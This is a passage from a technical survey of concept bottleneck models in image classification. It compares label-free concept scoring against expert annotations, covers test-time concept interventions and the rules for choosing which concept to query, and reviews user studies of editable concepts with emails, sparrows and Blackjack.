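None of these tests measures whether a concept's score is correct. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, checked this for LaBo, the label-free model and VLG-CBM on three datasets with expert annotations. They gave every model the experts' own list of concepts, so that poor scores could not result from a poor list. They measured agreement by AUC because a model that always answers "no" to a rare concept can still have high accuracy. The scores often differed considerably from the annotations, and a model's task performance did not reliably indicate the quality of its concepts.

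*Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with overlapping authors, reports the same comparison on four datasets. The tasks were to find a red pill-shaped object in computer-generated scenes (3dshapes), tell men from women in celebrity photographs (CelebA), tell malignant from benign skin lesions (Derma), and name the bird species (CUB). The concepts included object colours, hair colour and makeup, the seven types of lesion, and the 112 bird attributes.

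| Concept AUC | 3dshapes | CelebA | Derma | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck, all images annotated | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| LaBo | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Label-free model | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.91 |

On CUB, the label-free model predicted species almost as well as the fully annotated bottleneck (F1 of 0.67 versus 0.69), but its concept scores ranked the birds slightly worse than chance. On CelebA, all three models predicted the label with an F1 of at least 0.98, compared with 0.96 for the fully annotated model, but their concept scores were only moderately better than chance. A user who read these concept scores as facts about the photographs would often be wrong.

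VLG-CBM's AUC of 0.91 on CUB is the one good result, and it may overstate how well the model detects individual attributes. Both the detector's usual labels and CUB's majority-voted attributes depend heavily on the species, so a concept predictor that recognises the species can match them without detecting the attribute. On the other three datasets, VLG-CBM had the lowest AUC of the three models.

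Human annotation is an imperfect standard too. Yan and colleagues predicted bird species from all 312 CUB attributes with 47.4% accuracy using the annotators' yes-or-no marks and 52.6% using CLIP's scores for the same attributes. They conclude that the human marks are noisier. Leakage would also produce this result, since a CLIP score can reflect much about a bird besides the named attribute.

### A test with known answers

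Schmalwasser and colleagues avoided noisy annotation by using Elements, a set of drawn objects whose shape, colour and texture are known exactly. Each label is a combination of these properties, such as "red striped square". They trained several kinds of concept predictor, then computed the label from the scores both with a label predictor trained on those scores, as usual, and with an "oracle" that applied the correct rule for turning true concepts into labels. Because its rule was fixed, the oracle could not adapt to scores with the wrong meaning.

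| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy, learned predictor | Label accuracy, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, 25% flipped at random | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| CLIP similarities (label-free) | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| DINOv3 similarities (label-free) | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Grounding DINO boxes (VLG-CBM) | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

None of these failures showed in the learned predictor's results. With VLG-CBM's scores, the oracle was barely more accurate than guessing, which gives about 0.03 for 36 classes. VLG-CBM's concept accuracy was still 0.85, because each object has only one shape, one colour and one texture. Most concepts are therefore absent from any image, and a detector that misses nearly every concept present is still usually right. Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute the misses to the images, which show plain shapes on white backgrounds and look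 very different from the photographs Grounding DINO was trained on. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how often the detector fails on birds.

The first row shows that wrong labels alone need not spoil a concept. What matters is whether the errors follow a pattern in the image. Write c̃(x) for the substitute label and c(x) for the true one. For a linear concept predictor with a standard loss, training on the substitutes ends at a point where the gradient of the true loss is proportional to the average of

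(c̃(x) − c(x)) · b(x).

If the errors are unrelated to the features b(x), this average is close to zero, and the predictor is roughly the one that the true labels would have produced. But if an image-text model detects a boat whenever there is water, the errors correlate with the features for water. The "boat" score then partly measures water, and training on more images of the same kind would not correct this.

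On the first 50 CUB attributes, the errors of CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO were all statistically significantly correlated with the backbone's features, while errors from flipping 40% of the labels at random were not. Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest choosing between labelling methods by the average size of this correlation. On Elements, Grounding DINO would be chosen because its average is the lowest (0.142, against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3), even though its scores were useless to the oracle. The correlation therefore seems a poor basis for choosing a method, though it may help to explain a failure.

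Post-hoc models that learn a concept from example images in another dataset have a different weakness, because a concept such as "striped" may look different there. When the examples for Elements came from visually unrelated images, the oracle's accuracy fell to 0.21, while the learned predictor's stayed at 1.00. Developers can detect this problem without concept labels for their own images. They train a classifier on the backbone's features to tell the two datasets apart, then compute 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is the classifier's error rate. The result is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 2 if it is always right. On Elements, this number correlated above 0.9 with the accuracy that the concept predictors lost when moved to new images. Between CUB and Broden, a general collection of images with annotated concepts, the correlation was above 0.85.

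### What human raters found

Most of the favourable evidence comes from human judgements of concepts or explanations. Yang and colleagues, who developed LaBo, had raters judge whether concepts are true of their classes (factuality) and whether CLIP's matches between concepts and images agree with human judgement (groundability). As noted in the section on concept lists, raters dismissed fairly few of LaBo's most heavily weighted phrases as non-visual or nonsensical.

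Oikarinen and colleagues had crowd workers evaluate the label-free model's explanations, and Srivastava and colleagues followed their procedure to compare that model with VLG-CBM. Workers saw an image with the top five concepts from each model and rated which explanation was more reasonable, on a scale where 3 means equally good and 5 strongly favours VLG-CBM. Over 200 images with three workers each, the average rating was 3.33, with a standard deviation of 1.54. This is a mild preference for VLG-CBM, but the ratings only compare the two explanations, so both could be wrong.

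These ratings and the low AUCs can both be right, because raters mostly see a model's strongest concepts, while AUC also counts images where a concept is present but its score is low. The label-free model's cubed similarity measure makes such a gap likely, because it depends mostly on how well a neuron matches CLIP on the few most extreme images. That may be good enough for someone browsing examples of a concept, but not for a radiologist who needs to know whether a particular x-ray shows a bone spur.

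### Repair with a few hundred annotated images

*Concepts Worth Having* proposes a compromise in which people annotate a small part of the training set. An image-text model or other pretrained network first turns every image into a vector z. For each concept, Debole and colleagues then fit a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts the value for a new image from annotated images with similar vectors and also estimates how uncertain the prediction is. It measures the similarity of two images by

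K(z, z′) = α² exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2ρ²),

where training sets the scale α and the distance ρ. An annotated image at distance ρ has 61% of the maximum similarity, and one at distance 3ρ has about 1%. A linear label predictor, fitted on all the training images, completes the model. CLIP's text encoder plays no part in scoring the concepts. The method relies on CLIP to place similar images close together, which it does more reliably than it matches images to phrases.

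The experiments started with 40 annotated images and added 60 in each of five rounds, for a total of 340. The concepts chosen for annotation in each round were those for which the Gaussian process's predictions were most uncertain. The 340 images made up 0.71% of the training images for 3dshapes, 1.4% for CelebA, 4.8% for Derma and 7% for CUB.

| Concept AUC | 3dshapes | CelebA | Derma | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
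| Ordinary bottleneck, 340 images annotated | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Gaussian process on CLIP vectors, 340 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Gaussian process on DINOv3 vectors, 340 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

With DINOv3, the method beat all three models without human labels on every dataset, and on Derma it matched the bottleneck trained on full annotation (0.91). Much of the gain comes from the human labels. Even an ordinary bottleneck trained on the same number of images had a higher AUC than LaBo, the label-free model and VLG-CBM on every dataset except CUB, where VLG-CBM was ahead. On DINOv3 vectors, a linear classifier for each concept did about as well as the Gaussian process on CelebA and Derma. Someone with a few hundred annotated images could reasonably try the linear classifiers first.

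Annotating even 340 images in full takes 38,080 judgements, because each bird has 112 attributes, though this is far fewer than the 537,600 needed for all 4,800 training images. The experiments used annotations from the existing datasets, and labels from new annotators would probably be less consistent than CUB's standardised ones.

Scores that agree better with annotators can still mix concepts. For example, the score for "bangs" can depend partly on hair colour. Debole and colleagues also measured disentanglement, which is 1 if each score is informative about only one concept. On CelebA it rose from at most 0.29 in the three models without human labels to 0.43 with DINOv3 vectors, still far below the 0.75 of the fully annotated bottleneck.

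## Correcting concepts at test time

However a model learned its concepts, some of its scores will be wrong, and a person looking at the image can often see which. An intervention replaces a predicted concept score with another value and recomputes the label. In the three-concept example from the first section, the scores (0.3, 0.6, 0.8) gave a margin of −0.4 and the answer "species B". A birdwatcher who sees stripes sets the striped-breast score to 1, and the margin becomes

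2 × 1 − 1.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 1.0.

The model now predicts species A. The correction applies only to this photograph. It doesn't change g or f, so the next bird with similar stripes may get a score of 0.3 again.

An intervention changes only a number inside the model. If someone sets an x-ray's bone spur scores to "none", the model's new output does not predict how the knee would fare if a surgeon removed the spurs.

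### Simulated corrections of x-rays and birds

Koh and colleagues tested corrections without human participants, using the datasets' annotations in place of an expert who always answers correctly. For the knee x-rays, they used held-out data to choose one order for correcting the concepts and followed it for every knee. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error in the predicted grade from more than 0.4 to about 0.3.

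The independently trained model gained the most from corrections. It was slightly less accurate than the sequential and joint models before any correction, and more accurate than both after all ten. Its label predictor had learned from true concept values, which are what a correction supplies, while the other two had learned from g's outputs.

The joint model with λ = 0.01, whose concept scores did not line up well with the annotations, got slightly worse when true values replaced those scores. Accuracy alone doesn't predict how a model will respond to corrections. When Koh and colleagues replaced the three-layer f with a single linear layer, the models were about as accurate as before, but corrections helped them less, for reasons the researchers could not explain.

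The sequential and joint bird models need a different rule because their f takes logits. A probability of 1 corresponds to an infinite logit, so "true" can't be inserted directly. Koh and colleagues instead set a corrected concept's logit to its 95th percentile across the training images for "present" and its 5th percentile for "absent". If the 95th percentile for striped breast is 2.2, correcting the concept to "present" sets its logit to 2.2, which is a probability of 0.90.

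This rule suits common concepts better than rare ones. The rarest concepts on the CUB list belong to ten of the 200 species, or about 5% of the images. Their 95th percentile falls near the border between birds with and without the concept, so the value for "present" may be weak. Koh and colleagues suspected that the percentiles partly explain why corrections helped these models less than the independent one. A joint model whose f received probabilities, which a person can overwrite with 0 or 1, responded better to corrections, although it made more errors without them.

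They also corrected related bird concepts as a group. CUB records wing colour as several yes-or-no concepts, and a birdwatcher who reports a black wing answers all of them at once. When they corrected the groups in random order, accuracy improved substantially only after they had corrected several groups.

The CUB results make the method look better than it is, because the corrections came from the voted labels, which are the same for every bird of a species. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained a linear classifier on the true values of all 112 concepts, and it identified every bird correctly. Correcting every concept therefore gives the model enough information to identify the species. With only 22 of the concepts, the same kind of classifier was 84.9% accurate.

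### Which concept to ask about first

Few experts will check 112 concepts per photograph, so the order of the questions matters. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared several rules that give each concept i a priority sᵢ. One of them asks first about the concept whose score ĉᵢ is closest to 0.5:

sᵢ = 1 / |ĉᵢ − 0.5|.

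This rule ignores f, so it may choose a concept that hardly affects the label. Another rule estimates how much the answer would change the prediction:

sᵢ = (1 − ĉᵢ) D(ŷ₀ ‖ ŷ) + ĉᵢ D(ŷ₁ ‖ ŷ).

Here ŷ is the model's current probability for each class, and ŷ₀ and ŷ₁ are the probabilities after someone sets concept i to 0 or 1. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The expert's answer is not known in advance, so the rule weights the two possibilities by the concept's score.

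The rules disagree about the three-concept photograph, if a sigmoid turns its margin into a probability of species A:

| | Striped breast | Warm eyebrow | White throat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Priority by uncertainty | 5.0 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| Priority by expected change | 0.094 | 0.063 | 0.005 |

The first rule selects the eyebrow because its score of 0.6 is the least certain. The second selects the breast because stripes have the largest weight and finding them would change the prediction most.

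On CUB, Shin and colleagues needed 43 corrections to halve the error when they chose concepts at random, but only 12 when they corrected the most uncertain concepts first. On SkinCon, a set of skin disease images that experts annotated, choosing concepts by expected change worked best, but its advantage over random choice was smaller. A rule that starts with the concept whose score is furthest from the truth did exceptionally well everywhere. Nobody can use this rule in practice because it requires the true values, but its results suggest that better rules are possible.

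Computing the expected change takes 2k + 2 runs of f, or 226 for CUB's 112 concepts. When f is a single linear layer, these runs take little time compared with the time a specialist needs to answer questions. Shin and colleagues also found that sharing a fixed number of questions across a batch of images, so that hard images get more of them, lowered the error more than asking the same number about each image. When each question covered a whole group of concepts, halving the error took 11 of the 28 groups in random order, but 7 when the groups were ordered by uncertainty.

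No rule for choosing which concept to correct was best in every setting. A rule that picks the concept expected to make the label most certain did worse than random choice on models trained sequentially or jointly. Its rank on artificial data also depended on how many classes had similar concepts.

On SkinCon, correcting concepts raised the average error of sequential and joint models, regardless of the rule used to choose the concepts. Shin and colleagues suspect that leakage and an overly incomplete concept list were to blame. Even with every concept corrected, the error was about 29% on SkinCon, compared with zero on CUB. In their synthetic data, hiding half of the concepts left an error of about 13% that no correction could remove.

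Entering "no" for any body part that the photograph doesn't show can also make predictions worse. A black tern whose wings are out of view, for example, loses its "black wing" score. Shin and colleagues applied such corrections to CUB images for which the concept predictor g had already scored every concept correctly. The corrections should have changed nothing, but they increased the error more than sevenfold. Koh and colleagues had avoided the problem by correcting only visible concepts.

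The second habit is to give every bird of a species the same concept labels, chosen by majority vote. Most black terns in CUB have black underparts, but a few have white ones. A model trained on the majority's labels may need a high score for black underparts to recognise those few as black terns. If a birdwatcher truthfully reports white underparts, the correction can then turn a right answer into a wrong one.

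### Models built to be corrected

An ordinary bottleneck has to make do with whatever its concept list contains, and its training does not prepare it for corrections. Concept embedding models, which date from 2022, address the first limitation by giving each concept two vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent". Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, describe how the model mixes them. If pᵢ is the predicted probability of concept i, the label predictor receives

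pᵢ vᵢ⁺(x) + (1 − pᵢ) vᵢ⁻(x).

A person who confirms the concept sets pᵢ to 1, so only vᵢ⁺(x) remains. Both vectors depend on the image x, so they can carry information missing from the concept list, even after a correction. On a version of CUB with a quarter of the concepts, the concept embedding model was 74.4% accurate before any correction, compared with 56.5% for an ordinary joint bottleneck.

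Training can also include corrections. Concept embedding models usually train with random interventions, which replace the predicted probabilities of about a quarter of the concepts for each image, chosen at random, with their true values. This teaches f to use true values, as independent training does, while still letting it adapt to g's mistakes. A later version, IntCEM, adds a loss for errors that remain after sampled corrections. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025) note in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* that IntCEM also learns which concept to ask about.

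Neither method uses one correction to update another concept. If g mistakes a bird's breast for grey because the photograph is dark, it has probably misjudged the belly too. As *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out, a person may then need several corrections for related concepts. Stochastic concept bottleneck models, which Vandenhirtz and colleagues developed in 2024, pass a correction on automatically. They predict a joint normal distribution over all the concept logits, with a mean μᵢ for each concept and a covariance Σᵢⱼ for each pair. When someone sets the logit of concept i to z, the mean of concept j moves to

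μⱼ + (Σⱼᵢ / Σᵢᵢ)(z − μᵢ).

Suppose the model has learned that striped breasts and warm eyebrows rarely go together, with a covariance of −0.5 and variances of 1. The scores of 0.3 and 0.6 correspond to logits of −0.85 and 0.41. Confirming the stripes raises the first logit to 2.94, a probability of 0.95. The second logit then changes by −0.5 × 3.79 to −1.49, so the eyebrow score falls from 0.6 to 0.18. If the bird follows the usual pattern, this corrects the eyebrow score without asking the birdwatcher a second question, but it introduces an error if the bird has both features.

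Marcou and colleagues extended this idea to incomplete concept lists. Their model adds 20 unnamed, uninterpretable units to the bottleneck and includes them in the same normal distribution, so correcting a concept can also shift these units, whereas a side channel normally stays fixed. Training adds the loss L_int from the section on leakage, which penalises wrong label predictions after the true values replace all the concept scores.

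| Accuracy before corrections, in Marcou and colleagues | CUB, 112 concepts | CUB, 22 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck with yes-or-no scores | 69.6% | 47.9% |
| Stochastic model | 71.3% | 49.0% |
| Concept embedding model | 70.5% | 64.8% |
| Stochastic model with extra units | 71.8% | 68.2% |

With 22 concepts, the extra units added 19 points to the stochastic model's accuracy. Correcting all 22 raised accuracy above 90%, compared with 84.9% for the linear classifier given only the true concept values, so the extra units must supply useful information that the concepts don't. The model also outperformed the concept embedding model after only a few corrections, which is the more realistic case.

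L_int matters more as the side channel grows. Marcou and colleagues found that with 500 extra units and no L_int, accuracy hardly changed however many concepts they corrected. With L_int, the model responded to corrections about as well as it did with 20 units. But these results are averages over random corrections, and Verghese and colleagues' experiments showed that an average can rise even when the loss gets worse partway through many individual sequences of corrections.

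Passing corrections to the other concepts had mixed effects. On CUB, it improved the concept scores more than correcting a concept embedding model did. On Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2), a set of photographs of 50 kinds of animal, the concept scores at first got slightly worse with corrections. Marcou and colleagues also acknowledge that the extra units may barely change after a correction. The model passes a correction on only through the covariance it predicts within each image, which can be small even when a concept and a unit rise and fall together across images.

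### Label-free models without a true value to insert

A label-free model usually has no annotated value to insert. Its rescaled score for "a hat" averages 0 over the training images, and no particular number means that a hat is present or absent.

Oikarinen and colleagues' ImageNet model classified a strainer as a poke bonnet, a type of hat, partly because the concept "a hat" scored 2.70. When they set that score to 0, the prediction changed to "strainer". However, a score of 0 represents an average image, not one without a hat.

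Correcting a concept score works when that score is wrong. Oikarinen and colleagues identified three other sources of error: a wrong or ambiguous class label, a missing concept, and a poor weight in the label predictor. To repair a weight, they choose a concept that is clearly present in a misclassified image and matters for the right class but not for the wrong one. They then raise its weight for the right class and lower it for the wrong class by the same amount. For example, they changed the weights of "a green color" to correct a prediction from "cricket" to "grasshopper".

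Unlike an intervention, such an edit applies to every later image, so it can also break predictions that were right. Five edits, which changed ten weights, corrected 38 predictions on ImageNet's validation images and made 17 correct ones wrong. Overall accuracy rose from 71.98% to 72.02%, and accuracy on the 500 images of the ten affected classes rose by 4.2 points. The results cover only edits that helped on the validation images, so the gain on new images may be smaller.

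*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* tests corrections on a larger scale by adding to a score instead of replacing it. For every concept that an image's labels mark as present, the score cⱼ becomes

cⱼ + sδ,

where δ is the 90th percentile of the positive scores and s sets the strength. The paper's main test uses s = 0.5, because larger values spoiled many more correct predictions. A control experiment shuffles the labels among the concepts. Each image then gets as many boosts as before, but to the wrong concepts.

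| Accuracy | ImageNet | CUB |
|---|---|---|
| Before the offset | 81.74% | 76.46% |
| Offset on the labelled concepts | 87.06% | 83.16% |
| Offset on shuffled concepts | 81.08% | 53.54% |

On ImageNet, the offset corrected 41% of the errors and made 2.7% of the correct predictions wrong. On CUB, it corrected 61% of the errors and made 9.9% of the correct predictions wrong. The control shows that the gain depends on which concepts get the boost, and the paper attributes it to the match between the names and the scores.

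Class information in the concept labels could produce the same result. For the training images, as in VLG-CBM, an object detector checks only for the concepts listed for the true class. If the test labels were made the same way, every boosted concept is on the true class's list, and the offset gives the model a strong hint about the answer. Shuffling the labels would remove both this hint and the meaning of the concept names, so the control cannot separate the two explanations. Another of the paper's experiments shows how valuable the hint is, since deleting the scores of all concepts outside the true class's list raised ImageNet accuracy from 81.91% to 86.46% without correcting any remaining scores.

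*Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* deals with related concepts in a label-free list. If a user suppresses "animal" in an ordinary label-free model, "dog" stays active. The hyperbolic model places concepts in a curved space that has room for many branches, with general concepts near the centre and specific ones further out. Each concept owns a cone that opens outwards, and the concepts inside the cone count as its descendants. The half-width of the cone for a concept at distance r from the centre is

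ω = arcsin(2K / (√κ · r)),

with K = 0.04 and a curvature setting κ of 0.1. A general concept at r = 0.27 has a half-width of about 70 degrees, and a more specific one at r = 0.5 about 30 degrees. When a user suppresses a concept, the model also suppresses every concept inside its cone. A fixed boundary would miss some true descendants, so the model stretches the cones by a factor that grows with r, which the researchers estimated from 10,000 pairs of words in WordNet, a database of word meanings.

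In simulated corrections of misclassified images, the researchers suppressed a concept that had contributed strongly to the error but was absent from the image. This corrected the prediction for 19% more images than in the label-free model of Oikarinen and colleagues. Suppressing random concepts had almost no effect. Giving the label-free model a hierarchy from WordNet made no measurable difference, because WordNet contained only 101 of the 613 concepts for CIFAR-100 and had no descendants for the ones that mattered most.

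The researchers also report that confidence in the wrong class fell faster in the hyperbolic model, but this is weaker evidence because one action in that model can switch off several concepts. The method only removes concepts, so it cannot help when the model has failed to detect something in the picture.

### Corrections that stop helping on unfamiliar images

A person's help is most valuable when the image is poor, such as a noisy x-ray that a radiologist can still read. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that models with extra capacity often fail in this case. They added black and white specks to test images and corrected the concepts in random order. Once they had corrected every concept, an ordinary bottleneck model was as accurate on noisy images as on clean ones, but concept embedding models were still much less accurate on the noisy images.

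In an ordinary bottleneck, a correction replaces the predicted concept with a constant, so once every concept is corrected, nothing from the damaged image reaches f. In a concept embedding model, a correction only selects vᵢ⁺(x) or vᵢ⁻(x), both of which are computed from the damaged image. These vectors then differ from those in training, whatever values the person supplies. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning. Their proposed minimum standard is that, after a person has supplied some concept values, the model should be at least as accurate as the best possible predictor that uses only those values.

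Their remedy, MixCEM, splits each vector into a constant part and a part that depends on the image:

vᵢ⁺(x) = aᵢ⁺ + (1 − H(pᵢ)) rᵢ⁺(x),

with a matching formula for vᵢ⁻. H is the entropy of the predicted probability in bits, which is 1 at p = 0.5 and close to 0 when the model is nearly certain. At p = 0.99 the image-dependent part keeps 92% of its strength, and at p = 0.5 it vanishes. Concept predictions tend to be less certain on unfamiliar images, so a correction there inserts something close to a constant. Training also drops the image-dependent parts at random and adds a loss for the labels that f predicts from the constant parts alone.

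On clean images, MixCEM was usually within about two points of the concept embedding model. On noisy images, corrections raised MixCEM's accuracy much more than the concept embedding model's. The largest advantage was on a version of AwA2 with about a tenth of the concepts, where MixCEM beat the concept embedding model by up to about 48% and IntCEM by up to about 41%. It also led on images that were blurred, lower in resolution or changed in other ways. On bird images with new backgrounds and an incomplete list of concepts, MixCEM was more than ten points ahead of IntCEM after all the listed concepts were corrected.

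MixCEM is not robust to noise without concept corrections. On CUB with a quarter of the concepts, noise in 5% of the pixels cut its accuracy before corrections from 74.5% to 29.7%, not far above the concept embedding model's 24.1%. When the concept list was incomplete, corrections did not always restore MixCEM's accuracy to its level on clean images.

MixCEM also missed the minimum standard on CIFAR-10, where the concepts and their labels came from the label-free method. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute this to noise in those labels, so MixCEM may be less dependable for label-free models. The gate also relies on the model being uncertain when it should be, so a shift that leaves g confidently wrong would let the image-dependent part through. If the damage also hides a concept from the expert, the expert cannot correct it.

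### Experts who make mistakes

The simulations so far assume an expert who is always right. A model that responds well to good corrections also tends to respond strongly to bad ones. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) reports this pattern for a model designed to keep the evidence for each concept in its own part of the network. Inserting wrong values for all the concepts lowered its accuracy more than that of a concept embedding model, which can partly bypass the concept values.

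Pugnana and colleagues therefore train the model to decide when to ask. Each concept gets an additional possible output, "defer", which hands the question to a person, and so does the final label. A wrong answer costs 1, whether it comes from the model or the person, and every question to the person costs an extra λ. (This λ has nothing to do with the weight in joint training.) To keep the expected cost as low as possible, the model should defer when

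P(person is right) > P(model is right) + λ.

With λ = 0.1, a model that is 70% sure of a concept should ask an expert who is right 90% of the time about such images, but not one who is right 75% of the time. Nobody knows these probabilities in advance, so the model learns when to ask from training images that have both the true answer and the expert's answer. Pugnana and colleagues prove that their training loss leads to this rule under conditions that include training g and f independently.

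On CUB, the simulated expert's concept answers were drawn from the uncertainty that the original annotators had recorded. The model did no better when it could defer concepts to this error-prone expert than when it could defer only the species prediction.

The paper gets its near-perfect CUB accuracies by assuming instead that the expert always knows the species. With λ at 0.05 or less, the model passed nearly every bird to this expert. It classified about 75% of the birds itself at λ = 0.1 and about 89% at λ = 0.5.

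A test with real human labels is more informative about deferring the final answer. It used CIFAR-10 images with 16 broad categories as concepts, which are too coarse to distinguish a deer from a cat. With no penalty for asking, the system was 98.4% accurate, and the model still labelled about 82% of the images itself. With the penalty at λ = 0.5, accuracy fell to 82.9%, about the same as without an expert. The human labels covered only the final classes, and the researchers again assumed perfect answers for the concepts.

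Deferral can also show users which concepts need their input. For a photograph of a Nelson's sharp-tailed sparrow, the model deferred on five of the 112 concepts. Grass partly covered the bird's underparts, and its back was hardly visible. Simulated answers for those five concepts corrected the predicted species.

Pugnana and colleagues use the same penalty λ for asking the expert about a concept as for asking about a species, although most people find it easier to identify a bird's wing colour than its species. They also treat the concepts as unrelated, so an answer about one never makes a question about another unnecessary. The model learns the strengths and weaknesses of a single expert, so a hospital that changed radiologists would presumably have to collect new answers and retrain it.

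## What happens when people make the corrections

Researchers still test models with simulated corrections, which assume a user who always finds the errors and knows the true values. In *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026), a paper on cancer imaging, replacing only the wrong concept predictions with true labels raised the diagnostic AUC by 0.139 for lung nodules but by 0.011 for masses. The researchers acknowledge that this assumes someone already knows which predictions are wrong. Real users have to find the errors themselves, and may overlook them, change a concept that was right, or change nothing.

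### Emails and sparrows

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran two online experiments with 705 participants in total. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people decided whether a photograph showed a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow. Each person classified ten items without learning which answers were right. The participants had one of four levels of support:

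- none;
- the model's predicted label;
- the label and six concepts, each marked as detected or not detected;
- the same display, but with concepts that the participant could switch on or off to see whether the label changed.

Among the bird concepts, a warm-coloured eyebrow and chest and plain sides pointed to Le Conte's sparrow, while a crested head, a white throat and a striped chest pointed to the Savannah sparrow. The email concepts, such as "time pressure" for fraud and "operational tone" for legitimate messages, were less clear-cut. Switching a concept on or off set its score to the extreme value for "present" or "absent".

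The researchers chose the items so that the model labelled eight of every ten correctly. Anyone who accepted every label would therefore have scored 80%.

| Participants' accuracy in Bogani and colleagues | Emails | Sparrows | Sparrows the model classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 76% | 73% | 74% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% | 85% |
| Label and concepts, read-only | 83% | 82% | 90% |
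| Label and concepts, editable | 83% | 83% | 89% |

With emails, all three kinds of support improved accuracy, and the differences between them were not significant. Participants who could edit the concepts correctly classified 82% of the emails whose concepts they edited and 83% of the others. The concepts did help when the model misclassified an email. In those cases, people who saw read-only concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label.

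In the sparrow experiment, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than the group without support. They did not do significantly better than the label-only group, and being able to edit the concepts added only one point. Neither experiment therefore shows that letting people edit the concepts improves accuracy beyond showing them the concepts.

Some of the benefit of seeing concepts may have come from the instructions. Everyone in the sparrow experiment saw three example photographs of each species, but only the groups that saw concepts also received an illustrated list of the six features and the species each one suggests. That list could help people even if the model's concept scores were useless.

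The support helped mainly when the model was right. On sparrows that the model misclassified, people who could edit the concepts scored 60%, while the overall figures imply roughly 70% for people without support. This difference was not significant, but it is consistent with people sometimes following a wrong label against their own judgement.

### Who edits, and what editing can achieve

About a third of the participants who could edit concepts never did (31 of 87 with emails and 30 of 86 with sparrows). Participants mostly aimed their edits at real errors, but they left most of the errors in place. They changed a sparrow concept in 33% of cases when the model had it wrong and in 5% when the model had it right. For emails, the rates were 22% and 9%.

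When Bogani and colleagues left out the people who never edited a concept, sparrow accuracy with editable concepts rose from 83% to 86%. This was significantly better than the label-only group's 79%, but only just (p = 0.049), and still not significantly better than accuracy with read-only concepts.

The comparison is also no longer between randomly assigned groups. People who choose to click on concepts may look harder at the birds, and the label-only group still includes its less engaged members. Bogani and colleagues reply that self-selection is unlikely to explain the whole result, because leaving out the same kind of people did not produce a comparable improvement with emails.

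Their supplementary figures weaken this reply. With everyone included, the odds of a right answer were 1.65 times as high for emails, and 1.98 times as high for sparrows, with editable concepts as without support. Excluding people who never edited raised these ratios to 2.04 and 2.69. The ratio rose for emails even though editing an email's concepts made no measurable difference, as would happen with self-selection. It rose more for sparrows, so editing may have helped there, but careful looking may also help more with unfamiliar birds than with emails.

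Another comparison is less exposed to this problem. Participants with editable concepts correctly classified 88% of the sparrows on which they made an edit and 79% of the others. The advantage remained when the researchers considered only people who edited at least once and adjusted for differences between people and between photographs. However, people may edit most readily when they can see the bird's features clearly, which also makes the bird easier to classify.

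Bogani and colleagues suggest that editing helped less with emails because people already feel confident about them and because the email concepts are open to interpretation. When two of the researchers labelled the concepts independently, they agreed on 90% of the values for the sparrows but only 74% for the emails.

A simpler explanation may be that the email model had little to gain from corrections. Its label predictor was right 93% of the time when given the annotated concept values instead of g's scores, compared with 92.3% for the full model, so even perfect corrections would have raised accuracy by less than a percentage point. The annotated values helped the sparrow model much more, raising its accuracy from 81.4% to 100%.

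The researchers in the sparrow experiment excluded 209 of 551 participants, 196 of them for failing attention checks. Of those who failed, 130 had no support and only nine had editable concepts. If people who read instructions carefully also classify birds more carefully, the remaining unsupported group was unusually good at the task, and the experiment understates the benefit of support. To fill the depleted groups, the researchers stopped assigning people completely at random after the first 400, but the results for those 400 alone were the same.

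Editable concepts made people more confident about sparrows than they were without support, but not about emails. Overall trust in the model did not differ between the kinds of support. People who edited agreed less than the label-only group with one of eight questionnaire statements, that the system could do the task better than a novice. On a seven-point scale, their median rating was 4 against 5 for sparrows and 3.5 against 4 for emails. The difference is small and appears in both experiments, but only after the same exclusion. The statement was true, since the model was right about 80% of the items and people without support about 73% and 76%.

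Wrong concepts may also lead people to reject a correct label. In an exploratory analysis of the sparrow data, people with read-only concepts were less likely to accept a correct label when the model had more concepts wrong. People who could edit the concepts showed no such decline. The two trends differed significantly, but neither was significant by itself, and no photograph had more than two wrong concepts.

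### Blackjack players and dermatologists

An earlier pair of studies had similar results with far fewer people. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), Furby, Cunnington and colleagues had 104 people, mostly university staff and students, play 15 games of Blackjack. A model suggested moves in all but the first game. Half of the players had a model that chose the recommended move 98.9% of the time, and the other half had one that did so 81.3%. The concepts described the cards, such as the total value of the player's hand. Within each half, one group saw only the suggested move, a second also saw the concepts, a third could change the concepts with sliders, and a fourth had sliders and saliency maps.

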